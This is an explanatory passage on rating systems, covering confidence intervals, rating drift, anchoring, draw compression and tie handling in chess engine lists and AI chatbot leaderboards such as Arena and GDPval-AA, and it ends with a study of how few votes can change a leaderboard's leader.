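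The best-known use of the method is Go Ratings, an unofficial list that Coulom maintains, according to Renju News' *Whole-History Rating (WHR) and Renju Rating*. Past ratings on such a list can change, because new games alter the estimates of how strong a player and that player's opponents were last year. Past ratings can also change when a Bradley-Terry list is refitted. It is therefore safer to measure a gain between two dates using ratings from the same calculation than to subtract a rating published years ago from one published today.

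### Margins of error on Arena

Arena publishes a 95% confidence interval around each rating. Until July 2025 it calculated these intervals by *bootstrapping*, which means repeatedly drawing a new set of votes at random from the real ones and refitting the ratings to each new set. Some votes appear more than once in a set and others not at all. The spread of a model's ratings across the sets measures how much its rating depends on which votes happened to arrive.

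In July 2025, Arena, then called LMArena, replaced this with a formula based on the central limit theorem, which gives nearly identical intervals with a fraction of the computation. The company later published the code and reported that the whole calculation runs more than 30 times as fast as the old version.

Arena changed the weights of votes at the same time. New models have had little time to collect votes, and retired models can't collect any more, so some pairings appear far more often than others. Arena now gives a vote less weight the more common its pairing is. If the Bradley-Terry model described voters perfectly, this would only add noise. But when results conflict, as in the example of A, B and C, no set of ratings can match them all, and without reweighting the most common pairings dominate the fit. Reweighting also leads to wider intervals and more ties. Votes involving retired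 models still count, because they contain information about the models that remain.

Kovuru and Jannu point out another source of error. The standard formula treats votes as independent, but one person may cast many of them and bring the same tastes to each. They therefore calculate their intervals from the variation between judges. If only a few judges have voted, Kovuru and Jannu publish no interval, because it would look too precise.

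Arena later added a *rank spread*, the range of places that a model could plausibly hold. Arena defines the best possible rank as one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose upper limit is above this model's lower limit. Consider three models:

| Model | Interval | Rank spread |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X | 1494 to 1506 | 1 to 2 |
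| Y | 1488 to 1500 | 1 to 3 |
| Z | 1480 to 1490 | 2 to 3 |

Arena's announcement says that two models are tied if their rank spreads overlap. By that rule X and Z are tied, since both could be second. But X's interval lies entirely above Z's, so the ratings and their intervals are a better guide here than the ranks.

Ranks are harder to handle statistically than ratings. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) tested bootstrapped rank intervals on simulated leaderboards. The intervals covered the true ranks 98% of the time when no two models were equally good, but only 66% when some were. The paper's own method, which compares models pair by pair and corrects for the large number of comparisons, covered the true ranks at least 98% of the time in both cases.

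### The error of a gap

A claim about progress usually concerns the gap between two ratings, and the gap's margin of error can't be calculated from the two published intervals alone. Only differences between ratings have meaning, so the error of a single rating depends on what the list holds fixed. The next table gives 95% margins for A, B and C from the worked example, where each pair played ten games.

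| Held at zero | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C | Error of the gap between A and B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of all three | ±119 | ±109 | ±119 | ±195 |
| C | ±213 | ±195 | none | ±195 |
| A | none | ±195 | ±213 | ±195 |

A's rating looks perfectly certain if A is the fixed point, and very uncertain if C is. The error of the gap between A and B is the same every time. Combining the errors in the first row as if they were independent would give about ±160 for that gap, which is too small. (Which players a list should hold fixed over the years is a separate problem.)

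When the errors of two ratings are close to independent, as they often are in a large pool, checking whether their intervals overlap is too cautious a test. Two models rated 1500 ± 5 and 1508 ± 5 have overlapping intervals, but the gap between them is 8 ± 7, so the second is probably better. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) treats the order of two models as settled only when the interval for their difference excludes zero. Someone who checks hundreds of pairs this way will find a few differences that are due to chance, so a whole leaderboard needs a stricter standard than a single comparison chosen in advance.

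Confirming a small rating gap takes many votes. For two evenly matched players who meet only each other, Kovuru and Jannu give a 95% margin of error of about 681 points divided by the square root of the number of contests. That is 68 points after 100 contests and 22 after 1,000. Confirming a seven-point lead like Gemini 4 Carbon's in November 2026 would take about 9,500 head-to-head votes, though votes against shared opponents also help. A contest that the favourite wins 90% of the time gives about a third as much information about the gap as an even contest.

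## Rating drift and fixed reference players

Predictions depend only on the gaps between ratings, so results alone can't determine whether a player should be rated 1000 or 1500. The organisers of a rating list have to choose its overall level, and comparisons between years depend on how well they maintain that level. *Drift* is a change in published ratings that is not caused by a change in the players' strength.

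### When a stronger player joins

Suppose a rating list has two players, A at 950 and B at 1050, and its organisers keep the average at 1000. C then joins, and the results put C 300 points above B. The table shows the new ratings on this list and on one where the organisers hold A at 950 instead.

| Player | Before C joins | Average held at 1000 | A held at 950 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 950 | 833 | 950 |
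| B | 1050 | 933 | 1050 |
| C | none | 1233 | 1350 |

If the average rating is held fixed, A and B each drop 117 points, although neither has changed and A's expected score against B is the same as before. No rating drops if the organisers instead use A as the *anchor*, a player whose rating they hold fixed.

Elo updating can produce the same drop more gradually. If C starts at 1,000 and all three players have the same K, each game moves points from one player to another, so the three ratings always add up to 3,000. C keeps gaining points until the rating gaps are about right for the players' win rates, by which time it has taken roughly 117 points from each of the others.

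Old chatbots lose points merely because better ones arrive, as people often say, but only on a list with a fixed average. Arena's first list seems to have had one, since its nine ratings from May 2023 average 999. On an anchored list, a better newcomer lowers an old model's rank, but the old model's rating moves only if new votes change its estimated gap from the anchor. A strong newcomer can cause such a change, for example by beating the old model more easily than the ratings predict, but these revisions can raise the old model's rating as well as lower it.

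A fixed average can also hide progress completely. If each year's models are 100 points stronger than the previous year's, and the organisers drop the old models as the new ones arrive, the leader's rating stays the same every year.

### Inflation and deflation in human chess

A chess federation can't anchor its rating list to a person, because nobody's strength stays constant for decades. The overall level of the ratings depends on the points players bring in when they join and take out when they leave.

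A chess player who enters at 1400, improves to 2000 and retires takes away 600 points that came from opponents, who may not have become weaker. If this happens often, the ratings of players of constant strength fall, which is called deflation. A player who enters at 1600 but plays at the level of 1450, and quits after dropping to that rating, leaves 150 points to opponents. If this happens often, the result is inflation.

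Other rules can add points too. If K is 32 for novices and 16 for experienced players, a novice who scores one point more than expected against experienced opponents gains 32 points, while those opponents lose only 16 in total. This helps offset the deflation that improving players cause. Some rating floors also add points, because a player already at the floor can lose a game without losing points, while the opponent still gains some.

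FIDE's (2023) regulations require a first rating of at least 1400 and list anyone who falls below that floor as unrated. A player who enters at 1450, drops to 1390 and is removed from the list has lost 60 points to other players.

In recent years, deflation has been the bigger problem. ChessMonitor's *History of FIDE Ratings* (2024) attributes it to young players who improved without playing in traditional tournaments, particularly around the pandemic. When these players return to rated chess, their ratings are too low, so they take points from opponents who are playing no worse than before. Sonas, as described earlier, mostly blamed the way FIDE calculated first ratings.

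FIDE's correction took effect on 1 March 2024, as FIDE's *New rating regulations come into force* (2024) confirms. Each player below 2000 received a one-time increase:

points added = 0.40 × (2000 − old rating)

FIDE raised the ratings of about 350,000 players, according to Chess.com's *FIDE adds rating points to more than 300 000 players*. A rating of 1000 became 1400, 1500 became 1700, and 1900 became 1940, while nearly 70,000 players above 2000 kept their old ratings. FIDE also raised the rating floor from 1000 to 1400 and changed how it calculates first ratings, after a consultation that drew over 150 comments. In *Will it become fair enough?*, Krunic (2024) and Ken Regan, a computer scientist who studies chess ratings, discussed whether the changes went far enough. The standard in the interview is that ratings should reflect current skill uniformly across the system.

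This correction makes ratings harder to compare over time than a uniform shift would, because no single number added to the old ratings converts them into the new ones. It raised a rating of 1500 in February to 1700 in March, though the player had not improved. It also shrank the gap between players rated 1200 and 1600 from 400 points to 240, which lowered the stronger player's predicted odds from 10 to 1 to about 4 to 1.

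Drift can also affect only a few players. FIDE used to treat rating gaps above 400 points as 400 points, so a grandmaster with K = 10 gained 0.8 points for beating a far weaker opponent, or 40 points for fifty such wins. FIDE ended the rule for players above 2650 after Nakamura played a run of such games. Chess.com's *FIDE Scraps 400-Point Rule For 2650+ Players, 'Triggered By Nakamura'* (2025) quotes FIDE's chief executive, Emil Sutovsky, as writing that at least five others at that level had regularly played strings of very low-rated opponents in 2024 and 2025. The grandmaster David Howell replied that this "farming" had never been a big issue and that an arbitrary cut-off would do more harm.

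### How engine lists set their level

SSDF repeatedly had to correct the level it had set through games against Swedish players. Chess Programming Wiki's *SSDF* records that the association lowered the whole list by 49 points in 1985 and by another 23 soon afterwards. It then subtracted about 20 points in 1986, 3 in 1987, 18 in 1988 and 70 in 1989. On the list of 4 August 2000 it subtracted another 100, because the top computers' ratings were too high compared with people's.

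These cuts add up to about 280 points. Someone who compares an engine's rating from a list published before the first cut with a newer engine's rating from a list published after the last cut will underestimate the gap between them by that much. Two ratings from the same list don't have this problem, since each cut applied to every computer on it.

Lowering every rating by the same amount works perfectly only if every rating is too high by that amount. If rating differences are larger in games between computers than they would be in games against people, a cut that corrects the top computers' ratings leaves the weakest computers' ratings too low.

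CCRL uses its reference engine, Stockfish 10, only to standardise thinking time, not to set the level of the ratings. CCRL (2025) calculates ratings with BayesElo, which can determine only the differences between engines' ratings, so CCRL has to set the level of each list separately. This is one reason why Stockfish 18's ratings on two of the lists differ by 264 points.

SCCT (2021), a smaller engine list, explicitly anchors its ratings by fixing the engine Shredder 13 at 3275 points. Fixing it at 2275 instead would leave the rating differences between engines unchanged.

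None of these numbers can be read as a FIDE rating, even on a list once matched to human ratings. SSDF's games against people involved computers far weaker than today's, and those computers are connected to the current leaders through a long series of games between engines. The same rating gap may also correspond to different expected scores for humans and engines. Berg found that human favourites score somewhat less than the formula predicts, while engine favourites score more.

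How an engine compares with a person also depends on the conditions of play. In a forum discussion, *CCRL scaling versus human player* (2019), a contributor called jorose would bet on Carlsen against the engine Minic if Minic ran on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, but on Minic if it had the powerful hardware of a leading engine championship. People also memorise openings, which makes them stronger in the first moves than their ratings suggest. Jorose and another contributor, lkaufman, considered CCRL's numbers conservative, meaning that an engine rated 2800 there would be stronger than a person rated 2800 by FIDE. Testing this would take many games between people and engines under agreed conditions. The engines at the top of the list would win nearly all their games, so even a large match would give only a rough estimate of the gap.

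### Anchors on AI leaderboards

Chatbots are much easier to anchor than people, because a frozen model can keep playing without improving or ageing. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* tracks how models' ratings changed over time while holding Mixtral 8x7B at 1114 in every calculation. Mistral AI has published Mixtral's weights, so LMArena can keep using the same version. If another model's rating rises from 1200 to 1220 on this scale, its estimated lead over Mixtral has grown from 86 to 106 points.

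Agent Arena, Arena's newer list for AI agents, had the problem of the fixed average. Arena explained at the launch in June 2026 that the site assigns a model to each session at random and records signals such as whether the user marked the task as a success, rather than pairwise votes. A model's score is its results minus those of a baseline mix of models, usually weighted equally. If a model succeeds on 60% of tasks and the mix on 50%, its score is 10 percentage points. When better models join and raise the mix to 54%, the model's score drops to 6 points, although it still succeeds on 60% of tasks.

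On 18 November 2026, Arena began anchoring its scores to a set of established models, "so a model's score doesn't drop just because the field average changes" (announcement reproduced in Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*, 2026). The common complaint that old models lose points was correct for this list until then. The same update also retired one of the signals, so the new scores differ from the old ones in more than their anchoring.

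Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes GDPval-AA, a pairwise rating of models on professional tasks from 44 occupations. The models produce files such as documents and spreadsheets. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, an AI judge drawn from a panel of three, rather than a human voter, compares two models' files for the same task without knowing which model made which.

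Its fixed point has changed within a year. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis set the performance of human experts at 1000. In September it switched to an AI model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at its maximum setting, and fixed that at 1600. It also replaced its panel of judges with newer models and began to fit the ratings with a model called Crowd-BT, which allows for judges who sometimes prefer the weaker answer. In the usual form of Crowd-BT, a judge has a reliability q, and

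chance that the judge prefers A = q × a/(a + b) + (1 − q) × b/(a + b)

where a and b are the two strengths, as before. Suppose judges prefer A's files 76% of the time. The ordinary Bradley-Terry formula turns this into a gap of 200 points. If q is 0.9, Crowd-BT attributes some of B's wins to mistakes by the judge, and the gap becomes 269 points.

An anchor fixes the level of a scale but can't prevent this kind of stretching. Artificial Analysis also switched another of its ratings, AA-Briefcase, to Crowd-BT and kept the same anchor, GPT-5.5 at its medium setting, at 1000. It reports that the scores still shifted, though the order of the models stayed largely the same. When it includes AA-Briefcase in its overall index of model ability, it freezes each model's rating as of the day the model joins. This keeps later recalculations from changing old index scores, but two models added months apart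 may have ratings from different calculations.

Changing the judge can also change the gaps between ratings. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to write stories and had AI judges compare the models' answers at successive stages of training. They calculated separate ratings for each judge and warn that ratings from different judges do not share a scale. Setting the same training stage to zero for two judges would make their ratings match at that stage, but the gap between two stages might still be 300 points under one judge and 100 under the other. They also left later stretches of training off their graphs because no common calculation connected them to the earlier ones.

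### How anchors fail

Fixing an anchor's rating moves the uncertainty about its strength to all the other ratings. Suppose an anchor's only link to the pool is 400 contests against one evenly matched opponent. By Kovuru and Jannu's formula, their rating gap has a margin of error of about 34 points. A new batch of contests could therefore shift all the other ratings together by about that much, while barely changing the gaps among them. An anchor needs a long record, preferably against many opponents near its own strength.

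Retiring an anchor creates a slower version of this problem. The anchor's old results still count, but new models are never compared with it directly. They are connected to it only through chains of shared opponents, which get longer every year. The organisers can replace the anchor with a newer model by fixing that model at its current rating, but any error in this rating then becomes a permanent part of the scale. If nine successive replacements each have an independent error of typically 10 points, the total error is typically 30 points.

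A silent change to the anchor would be harder to notice. Its effect can be estimated from GDPval-AA, because DeepSeek released a new version of V4.1 Flash in October 2026 and Artificial Analysis rated it as a separate player. *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* lists the new version at 1746 ± 21, compared with the anchor's fixed 1600. If DeepSeek had updated the model without changing its name, and Artificial Analysis had rerun the tasks and kept the anchor's rating at 1600, every other model would have dropped by about 146 points. Claude Opus 5.5, the leader, would have gone from 1866 to about 1720 without any change in its work.

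Published weights prevent the developer from making such a change, but the same weights can still give different results on another company's service. Arena's changelog records that in August 2026 Arena switched the scores of two image models from an outside company's service to the models' native one. In July it had recalculated the scores of Claude Fable 5 on four lists from votes cast since the start of that month. Either step could move every other rating on the list if it were applied to an anchor.

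Ratings can also drift when the anchor stays the same but the mix of prompts changes. Suppose Mixtral trails a newer model by 100 points on everyday prompts and by 200 on hard ones. If hard prompts make up 20% of the votes, the newer model wins about 66% overall, a lead of 118 points. If their share rises to 50%, it wins 70%, a lead of 147. On a scale anchored to Mixtral, the newer model has gained 29 points without improving. Other models gain more or less, depending on how their strengths compare with Mixtral's.

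Such shifts do occur. LMArena found a substantial rise in the share of hard and coding prompts. In May 2026 Arena also began to count votes from ordinary chats with a single model that the site had converted into contests, and it warned that ratings could shift slightly as a result. The prompts in these chats were longer and harder on average. (Voters' standards can change as well, which a later section takes up.)

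### One anchor or several

Using several anchors reduces the drift caused by a change in any one of them. Suppose the organisers hold the average rating of three anchors, P, Q and R, at 1200, and an unannounced change makes P 60 points weaker. P's rating falls by 40 and every other model's rises by 20. If P had been the only anchor, every other model's rating would have risen by 60. With ten anchors, the rise would be only 6.

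Using several anchors also makes a fault easier to find. If anchor P's rating drops while anchors Q and R keep the same gap between them, the fault is probably in P, and the organisers can remove it. With a single anchor, a decline in the anchor looks the same as an improvement in every other model.

The organisers could instead fix each anchor at its own rating, say P at 1100, Q at 1200 and R at 1300. This is a stronger constraint than fixing only the anchors' average, which lets the gaps between them change with new results. With each anchor fixed, the gaps stay at 100 points even if new results contradict them, and the fit adjusts other ratings instead, such as those of models that have mostly played P.

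Adding more anchors doesn't help against a change that affects all of them. For example, if ten anchors are all older chatbots that handle hard prompts badly, they will lose to newer models more often as the share of hard prompts grows, and the newer models' ratings will rise. A better set would include models of different ages, from several developers and with different strengths, although no set can represent every kind of prompt equally well.

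### Common opponents in AI-judged tests

Some tests save money by comparing every model with the same opponent. In Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, for example, an AI judge compares each model's answers with those of one chosen model. Researchers call this model an anchor too, but replacing it changes which contests take place and so can change the ranking. When ratings are fitted to contests among many pairs, switching the anchor shifts all the ratings by the same amount, so their order stays the same.

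In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of common opponent matters. They had five AI judges compare the answers of every pair of 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard, which required 866,250 judgments. Then, taking each model in turn as the common opponent, they ranked the models using only the comparisons against it and checked the result against the ranking from all pairs.

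Mid-ranked models generally made the best opponents, while the strongest and weakest models made poor ones. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the ranking based on contests against Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model, had a correlation of 0.957 with the full ranking. The correlation was 0.818 when the opponent was OpenAI's o3, the strongest of the 22 models. Of the 231 pairs of models, about 5 were ordered differently than in the full ranking when Gemma was the opponent, and about 21 when o3 was.

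A lopsided contest reveals little. O3 beat all the other models on about 500 of the 750 prompts. If two models both lose to o3 on the same prompt, the judge's verdicts usually don't show which gave the better answer, though they can when the judge marks one loss as clear and the other as slight. For an average pair of models, the verdicts differed on only 45% of prompts when o3 was the opponent, compared with 61% for o3 Mini, the most informative choice.

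Don-Yehiya and colleagues also calculated how many prompts a test needs to detect a small difference between two models, where one does better on 55% of the prompts that separate them. It needs about 1,010 with the most informative opponent and about 1,370 with o3, so Arena-Hard's 750 prompts are too few in either case. They recommend comparing models directly if there are no more than three, and choosing a middling opponent if a test of more models needs a common one.

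Even with the best common opponent, however, the judge's ranking matched the human one only moderately. Its correlation with Arena's human ranking averaged 0.48 across the 22 opponents. It was 0.58 with Qwen3 32B as the opponent, the best choice, and 0.32 with o3.

A common opponent that starts in the middle of the field becomes one of the weakest models in the test as new ones arrive, and most of its contests become lopsided. A test that runs for years therefore has to replace its common opponent from time to time. Scores against the old and new opponents are comparable only if the testers run some of the same models against both.

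## Why rating gaps shrink among the strongest players

Suppose a chess engine plays a hundred games against last year's version and wins 9, draws 90 and loses 1. A draw counts as half a win for each side, so the engine scores 54%, which the formula converts to a lead of 28 points. The ten games that had a winner would alone imply a lead of 382 points. This is *compression*, the shrinking of rating gaps because many contests do not show which player is stronger.

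The same thing can happen without draws. Suppose two chatbots answer 70% of prompts equally well and split those votes evenly, while the better chatbot wins 90% of the votes on the other 30%. The better chatbot then gets 62% of all votes, 35% from the even prompts and 27% from the rest, which gives it a lead of 85 points.

The next table repeats the calculation for other shares of undecided contests, meaning contests that are drawn or that split evenly.

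| Undecided contests | Lead of a player who wins 9 of 10 decided contests | Lead of a player who wins every decided contest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 382 | no finite value |
| 30% | 220 | 301 |
| 50% | 147 | 191 |
| 70% | 85 | 108 |
| 90% | 28 | 35 |
| 99% | 3 | 3 |

If 90% of two players' games are draws and one player wins the other 10%, that player leads by only 35 Elo points. This limit holds only while the draw rate stays at 90%, and a much stronger newcomer might turn some of those draws into wins. In chess, though, the draw rate tends to rise as players improve, because they make fewer losing mistakes.

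### Draws between chess engines

Milvang found that stronger human players draw more often. Strong engines with plenty of time draw far more often still. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish that DeepMind published in 2018, its program AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. Each side had three hours, plus 15 seconds a move. AlphaZero won 96% of the decisive games, which would imply a lead of 565 Elo points, but its overall score of 57.45% implies a lead of only 52. A year later, Stockfish beat Lc0 in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, an online tournament with long time limits, by 10 wins to 9 with 81 draws.

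Most experts believe that chess is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. If so, a perfect player would be only slightly stronger than a very strong engine, as measured by Elo in games between the two. An engine that makes a losing mistake in 2% of its games would still score at least 49% against a perfect opponent, which corresponds to a gap of at most 7 Elo points.

Organisers can get more decisive games by starting from positions that already favour one side and having the engines play each position twice with colours reversed. Suppose the stronger engine scores 90% from such positions when it has the better side and 30% when it has the worse one. It averages 60%, which is a lead of 70 Elo points, even if the same two engines would be only 28 points apart when starting from balanced positions. The starting position has to be close to the border between a draw and a win. If it is completely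 winning for one side, each engine wins once and the pair of games is as uninformative as two draws.

A rating list that switched from balanced to unbalanced openings would show larger gaps between the same engines, even though their strengths had not changed.

Stockfish's developers test proposed changes on unbalanced openings, and they also use a different unit, *normalized Elo*, which divides the advantage in score by the variability of the results:

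normalized Elo = 347 × (score − 0.5) / standard deviation of one game's result

The constant 347 makes the new unit agree with the ordinary one when there are no draws and the players are nearly equal. For the engine with 9 wins, 90 draws and 1 loss, the standard deviation is 0.153, so its lead is 91 normalized points. A player who scores 54% without any draws has a standard deviation of 0.498 and a lead of 28 normalized points. Both lead by 28 points on the ordinary scale. Draws shrink the gap, but they also make the results less noisy, so the engine's lead is much easier to confirm. Its expected score is two standard errors above 50% after about 60 games, compared with about 620 for the player without draws.

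Normalized Elo therefore suits the developers, who want to find out in as few games as possible whether a new version is better than the current one. But it only partly undoes compression. When 90% of games are drawn, a small gap in ordinary Elo shrinks to about a tenth of what the decisive games alone would imply, and a gap in normalized Elo shrinks to about a third. Normalized gaps also may not add up along a chain of players, so they are a poor basis for a rating list that covers decades.

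### Arena's lists in 2026

Arena publishes separate lists for text conversations and for front-end coding, where two models each build a web page or app and the user votes on the results. The next table compares the top ten on several dates. The February figures and the November text figures come from Arena's pages. The others come from the 3 August and 23 November editions of *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on Arena's lists by the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

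| List | Leader | Tenth place | Span | Leader's expected score against tenth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text, August | 1509 | 1488 | 21 | 53% |
| Text, November | 1527 | 1501 | 26 | 54% |
| Front-end coding, February | 1567 | 1442 | 125 | 67% |
| Front-end coding, August | 1705 | 1561 | 144 | 70% |
| Front-end coding, November | 1824 | 1743 | 81 | 61% |

Between August and November, the top rating rose by 18 points in text and 119 in front-end coding. Drift in existing models' ratings explains little of either gain. Four Claude entries in August's top six for text had moved by no more than 2 points by November, and Claude Fable 5, the August leader, had lost 5. On the front-end list, Kimi K3 fell by 17 points and Qwen 3.8 Max rose by 2. The gap between first place and Kimi K3 grew from 29 points to 165, and the gap between first place and Qwen 3.8 Max grew from 37 to 154.

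The gain in text was small even though the lead changed hands three times. 杨 (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* that Claude Opus 5.5 took first place in late September with 1509 points, Gemini 4 Argon passed it four days later with 1525, and Gemini 4 Carbon took the lead at the end of October with 1528. These three scores were within 19 points of each other. On the November list, Gemini 4 Carbon's expected score against Claude Fable 5 was 53%.

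The span of a top ten is a crude measure of compression, because it depends on how many similar models are on the list. Six of November's top ten in text were Claude models. The front-end list had 41 models in February, so its top ten was about a quarter of the list. By December the list had at least 165 models, and the top ten was about 6% of it or less. The list's growth alone could have narrowed the span from 144 to 81 points, even if voters told models apart as easily as before.

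A better comparison uses the same two models on both lists. In text, Claude Fable 5.2 led Claude Opus 4.7 by 8 points in November. In front-end coding, Opus 4.7 had 1561 points in August and Fable 5.2 had 1824 in November, a difference of about 260, give or take the shifts in older models' ratings. (Fable 5.2 ran at slightly different settings on the two lists.) Voters would prefer Fable's web apps to Opus's about four times in five, but would be almost equally likely to choose either model's conversational answers. The text ratings therefore hardly reflect the newer model's clear advantage in front-end coding.

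### Easy prompts, voters who can't tell, or slow progress

Last year's model may already answer some prompts, such as a request for the capital of Peru or a polite email declining an invitation, so well that nobody could improve the answer much. Building a working web app requires many correct decisions, so two models have many more chances to differ. As models get better, the share of everyday prompts that all the leading ones handle well should grow, which would compress the top of the text list just as rising draw rates compress engine lists.

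Voters may also miss real differences. A user who asks for an explanation of a tax rule may not know which of two confident answers contains the error. Errors in a web app are easier to spot because the user can click a button and see whether it works. If so, the better model does give better answers in conversation, but the votes don't reflect it.

The remaining possibility is that models have improved more slowly at conversation than at coding. Laboratories may have put more effort into coding, or models may already have been good at everyday chat. Compression can't fully explain the difference between the two lists, because it shrinks gaps but doesn't reverse them. In November, Gemini 4 Carbon led Claude Opus 5.5 by 20 points in text and trailed it by 50 in front-end coding. The subject doesn't explain this reversal either, because Gemini 4 Carbon was also first, by one point, on Arena's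 text list for conversations about software. Models evidently need different strengths to talk about software than to build it.

Front-end votes may hide differences too. Claude Fable 5.2 led Claude Opus 5.5 by only 5 points on the November front-end list, but Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which draws on people's sessions with coding agents, put it 107 points ahead. The index does not use votes between two answers, so a point on it need not mean the same odds. Still, the long sessions seem to separate the two models more clearly than votes on finished pages do.

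These explanations can all produce the same rating gap. Suppose a new chatbot gets 54% of the votes against an old one. It might be better on 8% of prompts, where every voter notices, and equal on the rest. It might be better on every prompt, but only 8% of voters can tell and the others guess. Or the two might differ slightly in character, so that 54% of people prefer the new one on any prompt. The lead is 28 points in all three cases. The first case would call for testing with harder prompts and the second for better judges, but in the third there may be no hidden difference to find.

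Telling these explanations apart would take extra evidence, such as having specialists judge the same answers that ordinary users had compared. If the specialists consistently chose one model where users had split evenly, the users missed a difference between the answers. If the specialists also split evenly, the prompts were probably too easy or the models equally good.

### Arena Expert

In November 2025, Arena began its own attempt to widen the gaps with a list called Arena Expert. According to LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*, an AI model reads each prompt, without the answers, and judges whether it shows the reasoning or knowledge of an expert in the field. About 5.5% of prompts qualify. An older category, Hard, includes the roughly one-third of prompts that meet at least six of seven criteria, such as specificity and technical accuracy. The expert prompts that aren't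 in Hard are typically advanced questions on non-technical subjects.

A list with fewer votes tends to look more spread out, because luck pushes some ratings too high and others too low. LMArena therefore took 20 random samples from all prompts and from Hard prompts, each with as many votes as the Expert list. The average span of the top 30 models was then:

| Prompts | Span of the top 30 |
| --- | --- |
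| All | 56 points |
| Hard | 66 points |
| Expert | 84 points |

Expert prompts widen the rating gaps by about half and also change the order of the models. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, which uses data from 1 December 2025, rates Grok 4.1 above Claude Opus 4.5 on general prompts (1465 to 1460) but below it on expert prompts (1440 to 1545).

Grok led by 5 points overall but trailed by 105 on expert prompts, so the larger gap was not simply a hidden version of the smaller one. If expert prompts make up their usual share of the general list, Grok must have led by about 11 points on all the other prompts. The two models were close overall partly because their strengths cancelled out, which can happen even when few prompts find them equally good. Harder prompts don't correct for this, because they give more weight to one kind of strength.

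Something similar seems to happen within coding. On the front-end list of 22 November, Claude Fable 5.2 led GPT-6.2 Astra by 58 points. On Arena's front-end list for HTML alone, dated 4 December, Astra led Fable by 83 points. Some of the change may come from votes cast in the meantime, since both models were new, but the 141-point swing is far larger than each model's November margin of error of about 15 points.

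The wider rating gaps on Arena Expert don't show whether easy prompts or undiscerning voters narrow the gaps on the main leaderboard. Voters usually write their own prompts, so selecting expert prompts probably also selects more knowledgeable voters. LMArena attributes the wider gaps to experts' higher standards, but harder questions might also have widened them with ordinary voters. An AI model labels the prompts, so some that only sound expert will also be included.

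The wider gaps come with less precise ratings. If the gaps are 1.5 times as wide, an expert vote gives roughly 2.25 times as much information about the order of the models as an ordinary vote, but there are only one-eighteenth as many expert votes. When the Expert list opened, its leader, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning, was rated 1501 ± 26 and the second-place model 1484 ± 17, so the order at the top was no clearer than before.

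### What a tie between chatbots means

Counting ties as half-wins, as Arena does, narrows the gap between two models' ratings. Suppose 35% of the votes between two chatbots are ties, and the better one wins 60% of the rest. Its lead is 70 points if ties are ignored and 45 if they count as half-wins. Which estimate is better depends on what people mean when they vote for a tie.

In chess, a draw against a strong opponent is good evidence of strength. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that a tie between chatbots mostly reflects the prompt. They used three sets of Arena votes, covering text conversations, search and images, with ties making up 30–40% of the results. Taking the votes in chronological order, they predicted each win, loss or tie from the current ratings and then updated the ratings. They compared the usual updates with a version that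 left ratings unchanged after ties.

Ignoring ties improved the predictions in 11 of 12 combinations of data and rating method, even though the predictions still had to cover ties. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made no difference, so the improvement didn't come from using less data. The improvement was small; with Bradley-Terry, for example, accuracy on the search votes rose from 46.3% to 47.3%.

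Tang and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade 3,000 text prompts from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on prompts with a difficulty of 0, and 1.35 times as likely on those with a subjectivity of 0, such as questions with one correct answer. The gap between the two models' ratings hardly affected how often they tied. Among the tenth of votes with the widest gaps, ties were only 4–11% less likely than usual. This is a problem for the standard draw models described earlier, in which ties are most common between equally rated opponents and become much rarer as the gap grows.

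The results support the idea that easy prompts compress ratings, but they also limit how much of the compression the easiest prompts can explain. If 35% of votes are normally ties, a ratio of 1.37 means about 48% of votes on the easiest prompts are ties. Among the other prompts, the tie rate didn't clearly vary with difficulty, so voters often chose ties on hard prompts too. In some of those ties both models may have failed, and in others the voter may not have been able to tell which answer was better. The study counted both kinds together, and an AI model, not the users, rated the prompts' difficulty.

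A change in the share of ties can move ratings even if the models stay the same. The converted chats that Arena has counted since May 2026 never produce ties, because Arena discards a contest if the user skips the vote. In the example above, if these chats supplied a fifth of all votes and split 60–40 like the other decisive votes, the better chatbot's lead would rise from 45 points to 50. Counting these chats affects comparisons with lists from before May, but it doesn't explain the difference between the August and November lists, which both came after Arena started counting them.

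### When a handful of votes decides first place

Compression also makes the order at the top fragile. Huang and colleagues showed in 2026 that removing a small number of votes can change which models are at the top of a chatbot leaderboard. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi extended the test to adding and reversing votes in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026). They estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, changed the most influential votes first, and then refitted the ratings.

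In a set of 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models, deleting 5 votes, reversing 3, or adding 9 was enough to replace the leader. The next table gives the number of deletions needed for other records, including two from sport.

| Record | Contests | Deletions that change the leader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arena, text | 57,477 | 5 |
| Arena, images | 29,849 | 50 |
| Arena, web development | 10,501 | 179 |
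| MT-Bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 |
| NBA basketball, top 50 | 109,892 | 24 |
| ATP tennis, top 10 | 278 | 6 |

These numbers mostly show how close the top two are, just as an election decided by five votes is equally easy to overturn however many people voted. In web development, changing the leader took 179 deletions from a much smaller record, though only 12 reversals. The larger number of deletions is consistent with wider gaps in coding than in text.

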